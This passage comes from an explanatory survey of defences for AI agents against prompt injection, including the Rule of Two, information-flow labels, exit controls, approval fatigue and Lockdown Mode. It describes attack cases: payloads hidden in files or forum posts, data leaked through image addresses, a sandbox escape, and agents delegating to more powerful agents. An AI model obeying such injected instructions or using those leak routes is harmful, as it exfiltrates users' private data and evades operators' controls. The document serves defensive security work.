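In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and can return only a restricted answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, a payload in any of them could make it send other files to an attacker. If each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice, a payload can only get its own file included with the invoices, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

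The paper applies the patterns to designs for ten applications, including a customer service chatbot and a tool for screening job applicants, but does not test the designs against attacks. The argument is convincing where software enforces the restriction, but a developer who later adds a free-text field for convenience would remove the protection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It lists three properties, and an agent without human supervision may have at most two of them in one session:

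- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

This resembles Willison's three conditions, but the last property also covers harmful actions such as deleting files. For an email assistant, Meta suggests reading mail only from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending new messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The rule excludes the assistant many people want, which reads mail from any sender, has access to the user's private data and replies on its own.

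An agent may change its configuration during a session, as long as no attack can complete the full path. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule depends on the developer classifying sources correctly, which can be difficult even when the source is a trusted colleague. In Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, the assistant copied a payload into a new report, so a trusted person could have passed it on without knowing. Meta presents the rule as a way to reduce the most serious harm and acknowledges that it doesn't prevent misleading answers or careless approvals.

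### The price in ordinary work

Newer designs try to limit how much blocking disrupts an agent's work. When a policy stops an action, *APPA* (2026) offers the agent a permitted way to continue. None of 720 attacks succeeded against it, and it completed about 64–77% of tasks. In comparison runs with permissive policies, APPA and FIDES completed 90.0–92.5% of tasks, but attacks succeeded 30.0–39.5% of the time. The same software can therefore be fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on its policies, and an operator who loosens them to please users may lose most of the protection.

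Open-ended requests are especially hard to protect. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify an action from those that let outside text determine it, such as asking an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases for these open-ended requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds. A strict design can block the attack, but it may also block genuine items on the list because the user never named those actions either.

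Less restrictive designs may suit some operators better. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE, which checks whether sensitive arguments came from the user. Each lowered task completion by at most seven points, and at most 11% of attacks succeeded against either design for any kind of request. Both protect much less well than CaMeL, but they let the agent complete far more of its ordinary work.

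Labels also spread, because anything an agent produces after reading something sensitive may count as sensitive too, so restrictions accumulate as it works. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with more than 9,000 abstract tasks. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of passing data through others, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Using more agents also helped, but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor.

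No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues call for safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation never allowed a label to be removed, so its design partly determined that conclusion. It also used no language models and counted every sensitive tool call as a potential loss, though a real policy might allow many of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using digital signatures as evidence that a document came from a known source and so may deserve a less restrictive label.

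### Controls at the exit

Exit controls try to stop data from leaving or harmful actions from taking effect, without changing the agent's design. Each control relies on an assumption that has failed in at least one case.

| Control | What it assumes | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing addresses from answers | The filter recognises every form of address and acts before the browser does | EchoLeak used an overlooked form, and SearchLeak's request left too early |
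| Allowing only listed addresses | A listed service can't pass data to an attacker | Claude could upload files to an attacker's account |
| Browser policy | The browser makes the request, and no listed server relays it | Teams and Bing relayed requests |
| Network isolation | Neither the sandbox nor the computer running it offers a route out | ChatMate escaped to a connected computer |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't borrow wider access from elsewhere | ServiceNow's agents passed tasks to more powerful agents |
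| Human approval | The person reads and understands each request | Users approve almost everything |

The controls are still useful despite these failures. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, a list of approved servers stopped every reframed attack. A developer who finds an unsafe function in a listed service can close that function, as Anthropic did with its upload proxy. Finding and guarding against every sentence that might persuade a model is much harder.

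Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure it for each new capability. Someone who needs to reach a new website for one task may allow more network access than necessary or turn the sandbox off.

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked model can do by restricting the data it can read. Microsoft describes an attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public GitHub repository asking a coding assistant to add information from a private one. If the assistant's credential covered only the public repository, it would have no private information to post. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions someone has authorised, so operators also need to check whom the agent is acting for and whether the action is part of its task.

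### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every risky action leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic has an interest in promoting the classifier, and an adaptive attacker would probably get more commands past it than the 116 it missed. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is large enough to make routine human approval a poor main defence.

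Permission prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

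Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each command. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that users read the plans, though many rejections may be unrelated to security. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes systems that interrupt the user only for risky actions, which could combine strong security with few prompts. It found no product using such a system as of May 2026, although Anthropic's auto mode now comes close.

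*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may still be supervising it by watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every request. That could work when a programmer is following the task, but not when the agent runs overnight with nobody there to interrupt it.

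### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks many of the routes through which a hijacked model could leak data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting is optional, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

Lockdown Mode turns off or limits live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. ChatGPT can still browse, but only pages already stored on OpenAI's systems. This should stop attacks like ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, because the attacker's server never receives a request. It is also stricter than OpenAI's check for public URLs.

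A stored page can still contain a payload. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of the context, so a hijacked model could give the user false information.

The protection against leaks assumes that the attacker cannot use any function that remains on. Administrators can leave some apps on because work depends on them, and each one may provide another way to leak data. OpenAI's announcement explains how the mode limits connections but includes no attack tests. The mechanism is convincing for the functions it disables, but the safety of a company's setup also depends on which apps the company leaves on.

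### The poisoned forum post

The internal assistant in the forum-post attack has all three properties in the Rule of Two. A developer could comply with the rule by removing the forum from the assistant's database. That would stop the attack at the poisoning stage, but employees would lose any useful answers in the forum.

FIDES would label the forum post as untrusted and the internal documents as private, but its usual checks could miss this leak. Costa and colleagues check tool calls and treat answers to the user as harmless. In this attack, the data leaves when the browser displays the answer, without another tool call. FIDES could stop the attack after the hijack only if the developer also checked the answer before it reached the browser and treated the server behind any image address as a recipient. CaMeL's interpreter would need a similar rule.

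A browser policy would block the last step, the request to the attacker's server. Human approval would not help here, because the assistant displays its answer without asking anyone.

### Why these designs don't stop jailbreaks

All these designs are meant to make the agent follow instructions from the user but not from outsiders. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's messages are trusted, and CaMeL's planner takes its plan from them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the request for prohibited text arrives as a trusted instruction.

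Exit controls don't help either when the user is the attacker. Even if Lockdown Mode blocked every outside connection, the model could still display weapons instructions on the user's screen. An approval prompt would go to the attacker, who could approve the request.

A customer service bot that can only choose among prewritten replies can't produce prohibited text, whatever the user types. Context minimisation can also stop a customer's prompt from influencing a later answer, such as a price quote. These designs work in some narrow applications because they take away the model's freedom to write whatever the user requests. A general assistant needs that freedom, so it still depends on refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring.
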